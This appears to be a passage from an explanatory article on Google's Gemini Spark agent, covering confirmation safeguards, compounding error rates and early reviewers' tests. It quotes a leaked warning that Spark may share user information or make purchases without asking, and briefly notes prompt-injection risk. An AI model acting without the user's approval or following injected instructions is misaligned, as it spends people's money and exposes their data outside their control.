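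In January Gemini supplied the number plate and Woodward dealt with the person at the counter, but in November Gemini also did the talking. Steele says it must get approval before it gives out payment or private account details, but in Newsroom America's account Woodward approves nothing between making the request and getting the appointment. This is convenient when the instructions are clear, but it also makes new kinds of mistake possible. For example, an assistant that phones two dealerships at once could book appointments at both.

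### When a mistake leaves the conversation

Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, an example Google gave in January. The suggestion would be painful, but the user could ignore it. An agent that made the same error could reserve the table, pay a deposit and email the former partner an invitation. An agent that confused dates could also lose the user money by booking a nonrefundable hotel room for the wrong weekend.

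As its main safeguard, Google designed Spark to require the user's confirmation before sending messages, changing the user's data, buying anything or submitting a web form. Before Gemini starts to browse, the user can also review its plan and check that it has interpreted their personal information correctly. If this works as intended, the invitation to the former partner goes out only with the user's approval.

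Google did not promise that Spark would always ask first. Shortly before the launch, Android Authority reported on a leaked set-up screen for Spark, which included a warning, quoted by Nokiapoweruser, that Spark "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking". In August Google was still telling users that its safeguards did not guarantee protection against every risk, including prompt injection, which is more dangerous when an assistant can send the data it finds.

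Confirmation also depends on what the user notices. A checkout page shows the product and the price, but not that the user bought the same charger last week. A spending cap limits the loss but doesn't improve the choice. With a $50 cap, Gemini could still spend $45 on a charger too weak for the user's laptop.

Long jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Google has not published the figures needed to estimate this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that a job has ten steps, that Gemini gets each one right 98% of the time, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. The chance that all ten are right is

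0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of jobs contain at least one mistake. If the user catches the problem in three-quarters of those jobs, the share that go wrong unnoticed falls to about 4.6%, or one in 22. Real agents can do better than this, because they sometimes notice their own mistakes and try again. They can also do worse, because an early error, such as the wrong travel date, carries through every later booking.

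The remedies differ as well. A user can correct a sentence in an answer at once. Spark provided a link to undo changes it had made in Workspace, and a shop may take back a charger. But an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it, and personal details that Gemini has given to a website stay there.

In August Google called active supervision the most important protection against these risks, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of an agent that works while the laptop is closed. Spark could run up to 15 tasks at once, and a user who gets many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. Google also warned that users might be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled job ran while they were offline, and advised against scheduling anything sensitive. Users who follow that advice can still schedule plenty of low-risk work, such as archiving newsletters, but not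 some of the errands for which an agent would be most useful.

### What reviewers found

Early reviewers were often impressed by what Spark could do but less sure that it understood their lives. TechCrunch's *I put Google's 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work* (2026) calls Spark's packing list for an outdoor event "spot-on". Spark suggested lawn chairs, sunscreen and an umbrella for possible showers, and noted that the event did not allow dogs. But it could not put the list in Keep, Google's notes app, and offered a document or a draft email instead. Google soon fixed this, announcing a connection to Keep in *Gemini Spark updates*.

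In *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*, Rogers gave Spark access to emails, documents and a calendar, but it failed to recognize that Rogers's boyfriend was the most important guest. This resembles the misread relationships on Google's January list. People often arrange things with a partner in person, so a mailbox may contain more messages from a colleague than from a partner. The mistake is harmless in a plan, but if an agent had already sent the invitations, Rogers would have had to explain it.

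Peters (2026), in *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*, found Spark "shockingly good" at acting for its user but doubted that it was worth the price and the possible loss of privacy. Google has since removed the objection about price for most people by making Tasks free, but the objection about privacy remains and now applies to many more users.

A related feature lets Gemini operate the apps on a Pixel phone. In a more recent test, *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used it in November for groceries, food orders and rides, and found it futuristic but not perfect.

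These tests are too small to give a failure rate, and Google apparently didn't publish one when it made Tasks free. Woodward repeated the January statement about testing and remaining mistakes almost word for word, although a mistake could now lead Gemini to spend the user's money.
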